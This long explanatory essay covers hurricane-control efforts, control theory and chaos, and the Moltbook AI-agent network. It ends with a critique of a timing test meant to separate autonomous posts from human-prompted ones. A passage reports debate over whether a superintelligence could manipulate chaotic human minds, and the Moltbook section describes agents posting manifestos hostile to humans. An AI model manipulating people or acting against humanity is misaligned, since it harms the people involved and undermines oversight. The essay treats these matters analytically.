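The results became doubtful when researchers studied hurricanes that nobody had seeded. In 1982 Hugh Willoughby and two colleagues described a natural cycle in three very intense ones. NOAA's *35th anniversary of the publication first documenting the eyewall cycle* explains that a second ring of cloud forms around the eyewall, contracts, cuts off the eyewall's supply of moisture and energy, and eventually replaces it. This was very close to what the seeding was meant to produce. Debbie had two eyewalls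 on 20 August, and NOAA's *50th Anniversary of Hurricane Debbie seeding* says that such a cycle could well explain the changes in its winds.

Measurements inside the clouds undermined the case for seeding just as much. They showed that most hurricanes contain plenty of natural ice and little supercooled water, so silver iodide had little to freeze. The government had already ended the project by 1985, when Willoughby and three other scientists reviewed all of it and concluded that its apparent successes were doubtful, as NOAA's *30th Anniversary of Project STORMFURY evaluation article* recounts.

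Stormfury's instruments were good enough to show that Debbie weakened, but the researchers had no way to know how it would have behaved without the seeding. Gentry's 502 periods were a reasonable attempt at a comparison, but they covered tropical cyclones in general, whereas the project deliberately picked intense storms with clear eyes. Natural eyewall replacement is common in the most intense hurricanes, so the project tended to select storms that were likely to weaken for a while anyway.

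A fair test would have required seeding a random selection of many suitable storms and comparing them with the rest. Senesac reports that the project would have needed several hundred experiments to establish its hypothesis, but it seeded storms on only eight days in ten years.

The evidence had the same gap in 1947, when people blamed seeding for a hurricane's turn that it probably did not cause. In 1969, scientists hoped seeding had caused a weakening that was probably natural. In both cases, a dramatic change looked like an effect of the seeding because it came afterward.

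### Steering simulated storms

Computer simulations remove this difficulty, because researchers can run the same storm with and without an intervention and compare the results. They can also try interventions that nobody knows how to carry out. Many studies have simulated wind farms, particles in the air or cooler seas, usually acting on the whole storm at once.

More recent work tries to exploit chaos by finding small changes that will grow. In *Scientists show way to mitigate extreme weather events* (2023), the Japanese research institute RIKEN reported simulations in which such changes prevented extreme events. Studies of this kind used highly simplified mathematical models, but Sawada and colleagues then applied the idea to a detailed simulation of a tropical cyclone.

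In Sawada and colleagues' view, earlier simulations were flawed because they treated the uncontrolled run as the known future, even beyond the point where forecasts become unreliable. They instead picked one simulated storm to stand in for the real one. The control program's only information about this storm was a set of slightly inaccurate measurements each hour, which it used to update 100 other simulations with slightly different conditions. It then ran those simulations one hour ahead to find which small reductions in water vapour went with higher pressure at the centre, meaning a weaker storm. It made those reductions in the stand-in storm and repeated the process for 72 hours.

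The program could remove vapour only from the lowest layer of air, and the researchers limited it to progressively smaller areas. The storm weakened in every version except the most restricted one. Removing vapour worked best about 250 kilometres from the centre, near the most active thunderstorms, and the drier air there weakened the clouds in the eyewall. The University of Osaka's *Exploring the feasibility of typhoon control* (2026) reports that removing less than 1% of the layer's original vapour raised the central pressure by about 3 hectopascals and slowed the strongest surface wind by about 5 metres per second, or 18 km/h.

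In practice this would still be enormously difficult. Wherever the program acted, the reduction was equivalent to cutting evaporation from the sea by a quarter to a half. The target area was under 1,000 square kilometres at a time, but it moved as the storm changed. The simulated program also had accurate measurements every 10 kilometres throughout the storm, far more than aircraft and satellites collect in a real one. Sawada and colleagues mention films of chemicals on the water that might slow evaporation, but nobody knows how well these would work on a rough ocean or what side effects they would have. The university calls the intervention impractical.

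As in Stormfury, a field trial would also have trouble separating the effect of the intervention from natural changes in the storm. Debbie's winds fell by 56 km/h in a day, quite possibly without human help, so an effect of 18 km/h would be hard to detect in a single storm.

### Japan's plan for real typhoons

This research belongs to Moonshot Goal 8, a Japanese government programme that began in 2022 and aims to make extreme weather controllable by 2050. *Typhoon control research aiming for a safe and prosperous society*, from the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), gives two milestones for the programme's typhoon project. By 2027 the researchers are to identify feasible methods through simulation and start building a device. By 2032 they are to begin outdoor experiments, after reaching agreement on the ethical, legal and social questions.

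These questions matter because an intervention might move a storm as well as weaken it. JST's *Progress Report* describes simulations in which seeding at the time Typhoon Jebi formed, or two days earlier, changed its path. If that worked on a real storm, a government that protected one town could send the storm to another, which is what people in Savannah believed had happened to them.

In 2025 and 2026 the field was still mainly working on theory and simulations. This work made up much of the programme of *From Weather Predictability to Controllability*, a session at the Japanese geoscience conference JpGU in May 2026. One talk covered aircraft observations of supercooled droplets in Typhoon Halong in 2025. Such measurements matter because the shortage of supercooled water was one of the main reasons for abandoning Stormfury.

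Time is another obstacle. Masashi Minamide, who worked on the simulated cyclone, gives an example in the University of Tokyo's *Ensemble reanalysis/reforecast of extreme weather events*. If weakening a storm meant removing 20% of the vapour in some region, and the equipment could remove 10% an hour, the work would have to start two hours in advance. Researchers would need to know by then that the storm was coming and where to act. Minamide says current knowledge does not give enough warning for this.

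### Better forecasts of storms nobody can steer

Hurricane warning times are improving quickly, largely because of AI. AI models learn from records of past weather, whereas conventional models rely on physical equations. AFP reported in November 2026 that the US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025 (*AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*). On average, Google DeepMind's model is as accurate three days ahead as earlier models were two days ahead.

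In the 2026 Atlantic season up to 6 September, the same model's five-day forecasts of storm paths were up to 30% better than the center's official ones, according to Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026). News On Japan's *Can AI Predict Typhoons Better Than Supercomputers?* reported that AI predicted the path of a typhoon approaching Okinawa that October better than conventional supercomputer models did.

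None of this has given anyone more control over a hurricane's wind or path. Forecasting and control share some mathematics, and an AI weather model can test interventions much faster than a conventional one. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) uses AI models to search for changes in the atmosphere that would reduce extreme rainfall. But the search takes place in a simulation, and someone would still need equipment to make those changes in the real atmosphere.

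For now, the extra day of warning is useful mainly because it gives people time to evacuate or board up windows. People also strongly influence how much a storm destroys. Gentry calculated that average annual hurricane damage in the United States rose from $13 million in 1915–1924 to $432 million in the 1960s, an increase of 650% even after adjusting for construction costs. He expected it to keep rising because Americans kept putting up valuable buildings in exposed places. NOAA, whose predecessors helped run Stormfury, now recommends proper building codes and better preparation.

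## Whether control requires prediction

Being able to predict something, such as a hurricane, is not enough to control it. Step 3 of the argument depends on the reverse claim, that if nobody can predict something, nobody controls it. Whether this is true depends on how much control a person wants and what exactly they would have to predict.

### Degrees of control

A person standing in a river with a rock has several kinds of control over a whirlpool. They can start it by dropping the rock into the current and stop it by lifting the rock out. They can bound it, or keep it within limits, by fixing boards in the water on either side. Steering means moving the outcome to a chosen value and being able to choose another later. The person might turn the rock until the whirlpool is three centimetres across, then turn it again to get four. Specifying the whirlpool in detail would mean deciding the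 path of every bit of water in it.

These kinds of control require different amounts of knowledge. Lifting the rock out works no matter what the water was about to do. To put up boards that hold, the person needs to know how hard the water might push, but not when. Only specifying the whirlpool in detail requires something close to a complete model of the flow. Having one kind of control also doesn't guarantee having another. Someone who starts a fire by dropping a match in dry grass may be unable to stop it.

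### How a thermostat manages without forecasts

A thermostat works by feedback, which means measuring the outcome and using the measurement to set the next action. Suppose a room loses between 0 and 1°C every ten minutes, depending on the weather and whether the door is open. When the heater is on, it adds 1.5°C in the same time. Every ten minutes the thermostat measures the temperature, then switches the heater on if the room is below 21°C and off otherwise.

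If the room is at 21°C or above, it can cool by at most 1°C before the next measurement, so it will not fall below 20°C. If it is between 20 and 21°C, the heater more than makes up for the loss, but cannot take the room as high as 22.5°C. So once the temperature is between 20 and 22.5°C, it stays there, whatever order the draughts come in. The designer only needs to know that the heater warms the room faster than the worst draught cools it, and nobody has to forecast the draughts.

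Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, define successful regulation in much the same way. An observer chooses a "good set" of states, such as all those in which a room is between 19 and 25°C. The controller succeeds if the good set contains a group of states that the system never leaves once inside. Their definition applies to systems without randomness, but this thermostat passes the test for every possible sequence of heat losses.

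A feedback controller can respond only after something has gone slightly wrong. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, call this error-controlled regulation and consider it "primitive and demonstrably inferior", because some variation always remains. They prefer regulation that responds to the cause of a disturbance, which in principle can be perfect. A cow's brain can generate more heat when the blood cools, but the cow usually reacts earlier, when its skin senses cold air. The cow still doesn't need to predict the weather, since it responds to cold air that has already arrived.

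### Having enough responses

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, helped found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. His book *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) contains the law of requisite variety, which is that the number of responses available to a controller limits what it can achieve.

Suppose there are eight kinds of weather, and without heating they would bring a room to eight different temperatures, from 15 to 22°C. The heater has only two settings, off and on, and adds 4°C when it is on. The best policy is to heat the room in the four coldest kinds of weather:

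| Without heating (°C) | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heater | on | on | on | on | off | off | off | off |
| Result (°C) | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 |

Four different temperatures remain, and no policy could leave fewer. With eight disturbances and two responses, at least one response must be used for four or more disturbances. Those disturbances produce different temperatures at the same heater setting, so there are at least four outcomes. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

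The reference article *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the law in this form:

*V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K*

Here *V* is variety, the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes (*E*), disturbances (*D*) or responses (*R*). With logarithms to base 2, the variety of outcomes in the room is 3 − 1 = 2, which means 2² = 4 outcomes. *K* is buffering, meaning anything that reduces variety without a response from the controller. In the example *K* is zero, because each kind of weather has its own effect. Thick walls might bring several kinds of weather to the same indoor temperature, so fewer settings would be enough.

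The law gives a minimum number of outcomes, and a controller may fail to get down to that number if it cannot tell which disturbance has occurred or if its responses are the wrong ones. The law also matters less where the surroundings themselves bring about much of the result. *The Law of Requisite Variety* notes that a bacterium looking for food can only increase or decrease its rate of random movement, but that this is usually enough to get it through quite a complex environment.

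Whether four outcomes are too many depends on the purpose. All four temperatures are between 19 and 25°C, so two settings are enough to keep the room comfortable. To hold the room at exactly 20°C in all eight kinds of weather, the controller would need eight settings, some of which would have to cool it.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

Conant and Ashby's theorem is much narrower than their paper's title, which states that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. The title seems to support step 3, because it implies that nobody can regulate a system well if nobody can model it.

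In Conant and Ashby's set-up, the state of a system and the action of a regulator together determine an outcome. The regulator succeeds if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, and is zero when one outcome is certain. Suppose that in some state the regulator acts at random, sometimes producing outcome A and sometimes B. If A is at least as likely as B overall, the regulator could lower the entropy by always producing A in that state. The best regulator therefore produces only one outcome in each state. If several actions would produce it, choosing among them at random adds needless complexity, so the simplest of the best regulators always takes the same action in the same state.

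Conant and Ashby call this fixed rule from states to actions a model. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, a post on LessWrong, objects that a regulator could meet this condition by doing the same thing in every state, which hardly counts as modelling. The proof also assumes that the regulator can see the system's state perfectly. Low entropy need not mean a good result, since a thermostat that reliably heated a room to 350°F would also achieve it.

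Virgo and colleagues add that the theorem covers only some good regulators, because Conant and Ashby allow for equally successful ones that are "unnecessarily complex". A related result in control theory, the internal model principle, applies to perfect regulation. According to *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), it requires a controller to contain a copy of the process that produces the disturbances. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that both results define an internal model so loosely that systems without one would meet the definition.

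Some writers still take the theorem at face value. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of the idea that computation is enough for a mind, accepts that regulation needs internal models and uses a thermostat as an example. Virgo and colleagues prove a version in which an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings. But these beliefs can be trivial, so the result gives little support to the view that controllers must understand what they control.

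### Small pushes on a chaotic system

Chaos ruins long forecasts, but it also means that a controller's small pushes can have large effects. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) sets out a way to use this sensitivity.

Their method is easiest to follow on the logistic map, a formula that biologists have used as a simple model of animal populations:

*next x = r × x × (1 − x)*

Here *x* is the population as a fraction of some maximum, and *r* sets how fast it grows. When *r* is 3.9, *x* jumps between roughly 0.1 and 0.98 without settling into a pattern. It would stay constant at only one value in that range, 1 − 1/3.9 or about 0.744. But this fixed point is unstable, because each step near it multiplies any deviation by about −1.9, which moves *x* to the other side and nearly twice as far away.

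The controller leaves the system alone until *x* happens to come close to the fixed point. If *x* is then 0.005 too high, the next value would be about 0.0095 too low without a correction. Near the fixed point, raising *r* by 1 would raise the next value by 0.744 × 0.256, or about 0.19. The controller therefore needs to raise *r* by 0.0095/0.19, or about 0.05. At the next step it measures *x* again and calculates a new correction to *r*, starting from 3.9.

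| Step | *x* without control | *x* with control | Change in *r* for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7486 | 0.7486 | +0.050 |
| 1 | 0.7340 | 0.7434 | −0.002 |
| 2 | 0.7615 | 0.7436 | almost 0 |
| 3 | 0.7084 | 0.7436 | almost 0 |
| 4 | 0.8057 | 0.7436 | almost 0 |
| 5 | 0.6106 | 0.7436 | almost 0 |
| 6 | 0.9273 | 0.7436 | almost 0 |

The controller never predicts more than one step ahead. Without control, a long forecast would fail, because near the fixed point an error of one millionth in measuring *x* would grow to about 0.1 in 18 steps. The corrections make *x* predictable even a thousand steps ahead, as long as they continue.

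Chaos can help the controller. A chaotic system eventually passes close to each of many unstable patterns, so the controller can wait for the one it wants. Small pushes are then enough to keep the system near that pattern, and the controller can later release it and wait for a different one. In a system that repeats a stable cycle, by contrast, small pushes change the cycle only slightly. Ott and colleagues suggest building chaos into machines that have to serve several purposes.

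The method requires an adjustable setting, frequent measurements and a local model of how the system responds to small changes near the chosen pattern. Researchers can estimate this model from past measurements without knowing the system's equations. The controller must also act before the deviation grows too large for a small correction. *The control of chaos* (Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues, 2000) explains the method with *r* at 3.8 and describes a trade-off between the size of the corrections and the time spent waiting. In the logistic map, halving the largest permitted change in *r* doubles the average wait.

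Random noise can knock the system away from the chosen pattern, and the controller then has to wait for it to return. If this happens often, the method is ineffective. Boccaletti and colleagues list successful experiments on lasers, electronic circuits, a chemical reaction and a rabbit's heart, but in 2000 they still considered it an open question how to control patterns that are spread out in space, as those in the atmosphere are.

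### Networks and flocks

A controller also needs parts of the system it can act on directly. In *Controllability of complex networks* (2011), Liu, Slotine and Barabási asked how many parts of a network someone would have to control directly to control all of it. Their standard for control was demanding, since the controller had to be able to take the network from any state to any other in a finite time.

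Liu and colleagues assumed linear dynamics, meaning that each part, or node, changes in proportion to the values of the nodes that link to it and to any outside input. The number of inputs needed depends on the largest set of links in which no two start at the same node or end at the same node. Every node that none of these links points to needs its own input, and Liu and colleagues call it a driver node. If there are no such nodes, one input is enough. A chain, in which each node affects only the next, needs one input at the top.

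In four real networks of genes that regulate one another, between 75% and 97% of the nodes were driver nodes. This surprised the researchers, who had expected evolution to make cells easy to control. In four networks of people within organisations, the figure was only 1% to 4%. The driver nodes also tended not to be the most connected nodes.

In *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011) accept the mathematics but object to an assumption behind it. In the model, a node keeps its value unless another node or an outside input changes it. Real nodes seldom behave like that. Gene products break down, for instance, and a nerve cell returns to its resting state. Adding this decay amounts to giving every node a link to itself, and these links alone reach every node. By the same calculation, one input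 is then enough to control practically any network.

Cowan and colleagues don't believe that one input could control a whole food web or power grid. They object that the method considers only whether links exist, and ignores how strong they are. A system may be controllable in theory but so close to uncontrollable that it makes no practical difference. The results also depend on other assumptions. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) places the changing quantities on the links instead of the nodes, and finds gene networks particularly easy to control. *Irrelevance of linear controllability to nonlinear dynamical networks* (2019) questions whether linear results apply to most real networks. The original percentages are therefore weak evidence about how hard any real system is to control.

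In *Effective Leadership and Decision-Making in Animal Groups on the Move* (2005), Iain Couzin and three colleagues simulated groups in which every animal avoided collisions, stayed near its neighbours and matched their direction. A few informed animals also had a preferred direction, perhaps towards food, and balanced it against following their neighbours. The others could not tell which animals were informed, and no animal signalled.

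In simulations of animal groups, a small informed minority could guide the whole group accurately, and larger groups needed a smaller proportion of informed animals. The informed animals did not have to predict what any other animal would do. They kept heading in their preferred direction, and the group's tendency to stay together spread their influence. Emergence makes steering easier in this case, because a minority could not lead animals that ignored one another. Committed minorities of AI agents can shift a group in a similar way. In the animal simulations, however, informed animals that favoured their own direction too strongly risked splitting the group, and when two informed factions preferred very different directions, the group tended to follow the larger one.

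### Partial control and total control

In the whirlpool post, meanderingmoose argues that partial control is no easier than total control, because the parts of a whirlpool's behaviour are interconnected and a model of one part has to include the rest. Meanderingmoose grants that partial control has more possible solutions, but does not grant that they are easier to find.

The heater is a counterexample, because it needs only two settings to keep the room comfortable but eight for an exact temperature. Another counterexample came out of a reply to Liu and colleagues, *Few inputs can reprogram biological networks*. In it, Müller and Schuppert (2011) pointed out that biologists had turned one type of cell into another by activating five or fewer of about 30,000 genes. This seemed to contradict the finding that full control of a gene network requires inputs to about 80% of it.

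Liu and colleagues replied that changing a cell's type is not full control, and used a star-shaped network to explain the difference. One central gene regulates all the others, which have no links among themselves. If there are 1,000 genes, setting each one independently requires 999 inputs in their model, while turning the outer genes up or down together requires only one, to the central gene. Under Cowan and colleagues' assumptions, a single input could in theory control every gene, provided the outer genes' products decayed at different rates. But the experimenter would have to exploit those differences very precisely, which is not necessary for turning all the genes up together.

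Someone with a ruler and a sluice gate could also control the diameter of the river's whirlpool without predicting it. They could measure the whirlpool, let in a little more or less water, and measure again. They would need to know whether opening the gate widens or narrows the whirlpool, which they could find out by trying it. The interconnections that worry meanderingmoose would affect the diameter, but the person could correct for their effect without modelling them.

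The claim is more plausible for someone who must choose a rock, drop it in and walk away. Because they get no feedback, anything they leave out of the calculation can spoil the result, even if only the diameter matters. But the claim also assumes that they design the rock by calculation, when they could instead try fifty rocks and keep the best one.

### Chaos and superintelligence

Heninger and Johnson argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023) that chaos limits what even a mind with unlimited computing power can predict. No measurement is perfectly precise, and in a chaotic system the error grows exponentially. They say that after about ten days, past climate records for a place predict its weather better than simulations do. More intelligence might extend that period somewhat, but could not remove the limit. They suggest that if human brains are chaotic in ways that matter,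 a superintelligence might find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over a person.

Several readers on LessWrong objected that Heninger and Johnson had concentrated on prediction and neglected action. One took up their example of pinball, in which the ball's path soon becomes unpredictable, and said that an expert player keeps the ball where the flippers can reach it and avoids the more chaotic parts of the table. Another argued that chaotic systems are especially steerable, because someone who can measure and model them precisely enough can direct them with very weak influences. A third held that no agent can control anything beyond its ability to predict.

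Ott and colleagues' method partly supports both positions, because the controller of the logistic map has to predict, but only as far as its next measurement. Control can last indefinitely even though each forecast is short. Chaos therefore rules out setting a plan in motion and leaving it alone for a year, but a controller that keeps measuring the system can keep correcting it. One commenter concluded that if human minds are chaotic enough that a manipulator has to keep intervening, a retreat in the countryside might be enough to clear the influence. Another reader doubted that chaos offers much protection, since ordinary people already manipulate one another easily.

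Step 3 is therefore false as stated, but a weaker version is true. A controller needs to know roughly what its actions will do in the time until it can act again.

### When emergence does defeat control

The most obvious obstacle is the lack of a lever. Project Stormfury had this problem, and better forecasts would not have solved it.

Slow feedback can make a controller fail even when it has an effective way to act on the system. If the thermostat in the earlier example received each temperature reading an hour late, the room could fall to 14°C before the heater came on. The heater would then stay on for too long, and the room could reach about 31°C, even with the same heater and draughts as before. In a system whose parts affect one another quickly, a problem may spread before anyone has measured it.

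A controller may also have too few responses. Someone with only an off switch can stop a system but cannot correct one fault while keeping everything else running. Interacting parts can produce many different disturbances. Unless buffering absorbs most of them, Ashby's law limits how closely a few responses can control the result.

Control is hardest when the system's parts adapt against the controller. Unlike the weather, a rival might change its behaviour to frustrate a forecaster. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter pointed out that less intelligent opponents could cancel a superintelligence's interventions if they had faster feedback, and could make themselves hard to predict by basing decisions on random numbers. Adaptation doesn't require intelligence. A farmer who sprays the same insecticide every year kills the insects it works on and leaves the resistant ones to breed. Repeated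 use therefore makes the spray less effective, and past results become a poor guide to how well it will work next season.

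## Mistakes about who is steering, and the Moltbook case

A system that someone could control may still have nobody controlling it. People sometimes credit a pattern to a leader who doesn't exist, or mistake a pattern for spontaneous when somebody is steering it. The impression that nobody is in charge is therefore weak evidence for step 4 of the argument, the claim that large AI systems have no single controlling party.

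### Leaders and seeds

In most flocks, each bird reacts to the birds near it, and the one in front just happens to be there. Many people assume that the front bird is leading the others. Mitchel Resnick, in *Beyond the Centralized Mindset* (1996), uses the term "centralised mindset" for this habit of assuming that an orderly pattern must have a leader or planner. Couzin's simulations showed that a few informed animals can steer a group, but they need not be at the front.

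Resnick studied the habit in about a dozen high-school students, who came to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for eight to ten sessions each and mostly worked in pairs. They used StarLogo, a programming language he had designed. A StarLogo user writes rules for thousands of "creatures", then runs the program to see what the group does.

Two boys who were learning to drive built a one-lane road. Their cars slowed down if another car was close ahead and otherwise sped up to the speed limit. They added a police radar trap, which made the cars slow down, and a jam formed behind it as they expected. Then they removed the trap. One of them predicted that the cars would spread out and travel at a steady speed, but jams formed anyway.

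Other students who saw the program were just as surprised. "I didn't think there would be any problem, since there was nothing there," one said. They thought a jam needed what Resnick calls a seed, such as an accident or a broken bridge. The boys looked for one by giving all the cars the same starting speed, but jams still formed. When they also spaced the cars evenly, the jams disappeared. The seed, in a sense, was the small random differences in spacing along the road, which grew as the cars reacted to one another.

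Two students modelling how ants gather their dead into piles assumed that a leader ant chose the place, or that somebody had marked it beforehand. Resnick concluded that people tend to explain patterns "by lead or by seed". In *Learning About Life*, Resnick (1994) describes a similar program that needed neither a leader nor a seed. A thousand simulated termites wandered among 2,000 scattered wood chips. A termite carrying nothing picked up any chip it bumped into, and a termite carrying a chip put it down when it bumped into another chip. After 20,000 steps the chips lay in 34 piles. Termites often took chips away from good piles, but they dropped chips only where they met other chips, so a pile that vanished could never start again and the number of piles could only fall.

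Scientists have made the same mistake. Slime-mould cells live separately and sometimes gather into clusters. For many years biologists believed that "pacemaker" cells attracted the rest with a chemical signal. In 1970 Evelyn Fox Keller and Lee Segel published a model in which identical cells gathered without a pacemaker, but other researchers kept assuming that one was necessary. Opinion shifted only in the early 1980s, after further modelling work.

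Resnick's *Decentralized Modeling and Decentralized Thinking* suggests that the habit of assuming someone is in charge has reasonable origins. Farmers plant neat rows of corn, and families and classrooms usually have someone in charge. When children used an earlier language of Resnick's to program several communicating agents, they always put one agent in charge, which one child called "the teacher".

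There is little evidence of how common the habit is. Resnick studied a small group of volunteers with no comparison group, and he suggested projects and questioned assumptions as the students worked. He called the study an "opening foray". In *Leveraging Fourth and Sixth Graders' Experiences to Reveal Understanding of the Forms*, Grotzer, Solis and Derbiszewska (2014) interviewed eight younger children about situations they knew well, and found that they thought in less centralised ways than expected. Children may find it easier to see how a school cafeteria becomes noisy, with everyone talking louder to be heard, than how ants build a cemetery.

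People can influence a pattern even when nobody is directing it. Resnick mentions that New York's port authority got 6% more traffic through the Holland Tunnel by stopping some cars before they entered, which reduced jams that nobody had been directing.

### Unplanned order in society

The philosopher Karl Popper attacked a political form of the centralised mindset in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He called it the conspiracy theory of society, the view that you explain a war or a shortage by finding the people who wanted and planned it. Popper thought this view descended from religion. In Homer's poems, events at Troy reflect the plots of the gods, and Popper thought people who held the view in modern times had replaced the gods with powerful groups such as monopolists.

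Popper replied that actions in a society nearly always have results that nobody intended. Someone looking to buy a house does not want prices to rise, but pushes them up slightly by joining the other buyers. Popper thought the main task of the social sciences was to trace such unintended results.

Popper admitted that some conspiracies are real but said that few succeed as planned. In 1995 the philosopher Charles Pigden objected that hardly anyone believes all social events are planned, so refuting that belief does not refute a claim about one particular event. People can also be among the main causes of an outcome they don't control. President Nixon and his aides conspired to cover up the Watergate burglary. Their plan failed, consistent with Popper's remark, but nobody could explain Nixon's resignation without mentioning it.

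Popper drew on an older tradition. In *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767), the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson wrote that nations stumble upon institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". The economist Friedrich Hayek borrowed the phrase for things that are neither natural nor artificial in the usual senses, such as languages and market prices. One of his examples is a footpath through rough country. The first walkers each pick the easiest way they can find, later walkers find it a little easier to follow them, and in time a path forms that nobody planned.

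In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek described how, when tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people all over the world use less of it without knowing why it is scarce. He used such cases to argue against central planning, because no planner could collect everything the buyers and sellers know. But he later accepted that a spontaneous order can rest on rules that somebody made deliberately. For example, a parliament that writes property law affects every market in the country without setting prices.

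### A social network for AI agents

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a discussion site where only AI agents were supposed to post. Within days it carried posts about the agents' own consciousness, manifestos calling humanity obsolete, and announcements of a religion called Crustafarianism, whose symbols were crabs and moulting. Screenshots spread widely, and Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity".

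*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) explains how an agent comes to post on Moltbook. A person runs an open-source program called OpenClaw on their own computer, installs Moltbook as one of the agent's skills and confirms the agent's registration by email and a post on X. The program then wakes the agent at regular intervals. At each of these wake-ups, called heartbeats, the agent fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it, perhaps reading the feed, commenting or writing a post. The owner can also send the agent an instruction at any time.

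Some readers were sceptical early on. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, a blog post written after the site's first weekend, explained one apparent act of rebellion as excessive loyalty to a human user, perhaps with some "direct human puppeteering". By then the security firm Wiz had already found that Moltbook had left its database open. The site claimed 1.5 million agents, but about 17,000 human accounts operated them, and the news site 404 Media reported that the flaw let people post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, found that several of the most popular screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed.

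A post might therefore come from a person using an agent's name, from an agent that its owner had told what to write, or from an agent on its regular heartbeat. Even in the last case, the agent has instructions from people. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), owners write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, which makes the agent more like a "programmable persona" than an independent actor. An agent set up by its owner as a prophet may preach for weeks without further instructions. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), a study of how people keep the agents' output novel, quotes an agent that describes itself as "User E's agent, not an independent voice", though what a language model writes about itself is weak evidence of how it works.

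### A test based on timing

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) tried to separate human prompting from autonomous posting using only the timing of agents' posts. At launch, Moltbook's instructions told agents to check the site at intervals of at least four hours. Li reasoned that an agent acting only on this heartbeat schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, whereas a person sends instructions whenever they like.

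Li collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents, covering the two weeks to 10 February. For each agent with at least five posts, Li listed the gaps between one post and the next, leaving out gaps of less than a second, and calculated

*coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ average gap*

If an agent's gaps between posts are 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours, the average is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.6, so the coefficient of variation is about 0.16. If the gaps are 0.1, 0.2, 12, 0.2 and 7.5 hours, the average is still 4 hours, but the standard deviation is about 4.9 and the coefficient is about 1.2. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced, and left the rest undecided. Li excluded comments because an agent may comment in reaction to others at any time.

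This test classified 15.3% of the 9,838 active agents (those with five or more posts) as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, and left 29.9% undecided. The autonomous group of 1,510 agents was under 3% of all agents in the data. The test could not classify the 82% of agents with fewer than five posts.

Li then searched for the earliest post on each of six themes that had attracted attention, and looked up its author's score. Moltbook had gone offline on 31 January because of the security flaw, so Li also compared how common each theme was before and after the outage.

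| Theme | Timing of the first author's posts | How many times more common before the outage |
|---|---|---|
| AI consciousness | irregular | 2.5 |
| Crustafarianism | irregular | 2.9 |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | irregular | 2.5 |
| Hostility to humans | undecided | 7.2 |
| "My human" | not classified | 3.9 |
| Secret languages | not classified | 1.6 |

None of the six began with a clearly regular account. Li attributes the first four to people, and reasons that the themes faded because they had depended on human effort. But "my human" faded more than three of those four did, and Li attributes that phrase to the platform, which had suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today". So a decline after the outage isn't specific evidence of human prompting. The first account to use a keyword may also have had little to do with its later spread. For consciousness, the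 keywords included "awareness" and "existence", which appear in all sorts of posts.

### What the outage can and cannot show

Li uses the outage as the main check on the timing test. Moltbook cancelled every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours after the site returned, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-operated agents came back first, as one would expect if the test identified them correctly.

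The comparison has several problems. The 36.9% figure does not match the 54.8% Li reports for the same category elsewhere in the paper, and seems to be left over from an earlier analysis. Li also says the autonomous share rose to 47.9% in the days after the restart because heartbeat-driven agents resumed before human operators did, and the two accounts cannot both be right. And if every owner had to reconnect their agent, the order of return shows which owners were paying attention, whatever their agents did afterwards.

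The outage may also have distorted the scores. It lasted about 68 hours according to the times in the paper, although Li calls it a 44-hour shutdown. If an agent posted exactly every four hours for the whole two weeks, apart from one gap of 72 hours around the outage, its coefficient would be about 1.6. That is well inside the human-influenced range, even though nobody had prompted the agent. Li describes removing very short gaps but mentions no correction for this long one. Agents that posted both before the outage and soon after it would tend to look irregular because of this gap alone.

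Even without an outage, an autonomous agent may post irregularly, because whether it posts at each heartbeat can depend on what it reads. If it posts at a random fraction *p* of its heartbeats, its coefficient is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts at half of its heartbeats scores 0.71 and counts as undecided. It would have to post at more than three-quarters of them to count as autonomous. Moltbook also shortened the heartbeat from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, in the middle of the period Li studied, so an agent that followed the new schedule would have changed its rhythm.

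Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents still running in March and found that 99 had irregular timing. Most of these were plainly automatic, since they typically acted again within four minutes. One had taken 58,995 actions, with a median gap of about a hundredth of a second. This measure differs from Li's because it included comments, but the result shows that a script working in bursts can produce irregular timing. Li acknowledges that the opposite error is also possible, because a person could schedule prompts at regular times.

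The results also changed with the method. Li's version of 7 February, which covered fewer days and included agents with as few as three posts, classified 26.5% of agents as autonomous and 36.8% as human-influenced. In that version, irregular agents were more likely to have owners with no followers on X and to write promotional posts, which supported the test. Both links disappeared in the version of 12 February. Li acknowledges having no set of posts known to be prompted or unprompted against which to check the classification.

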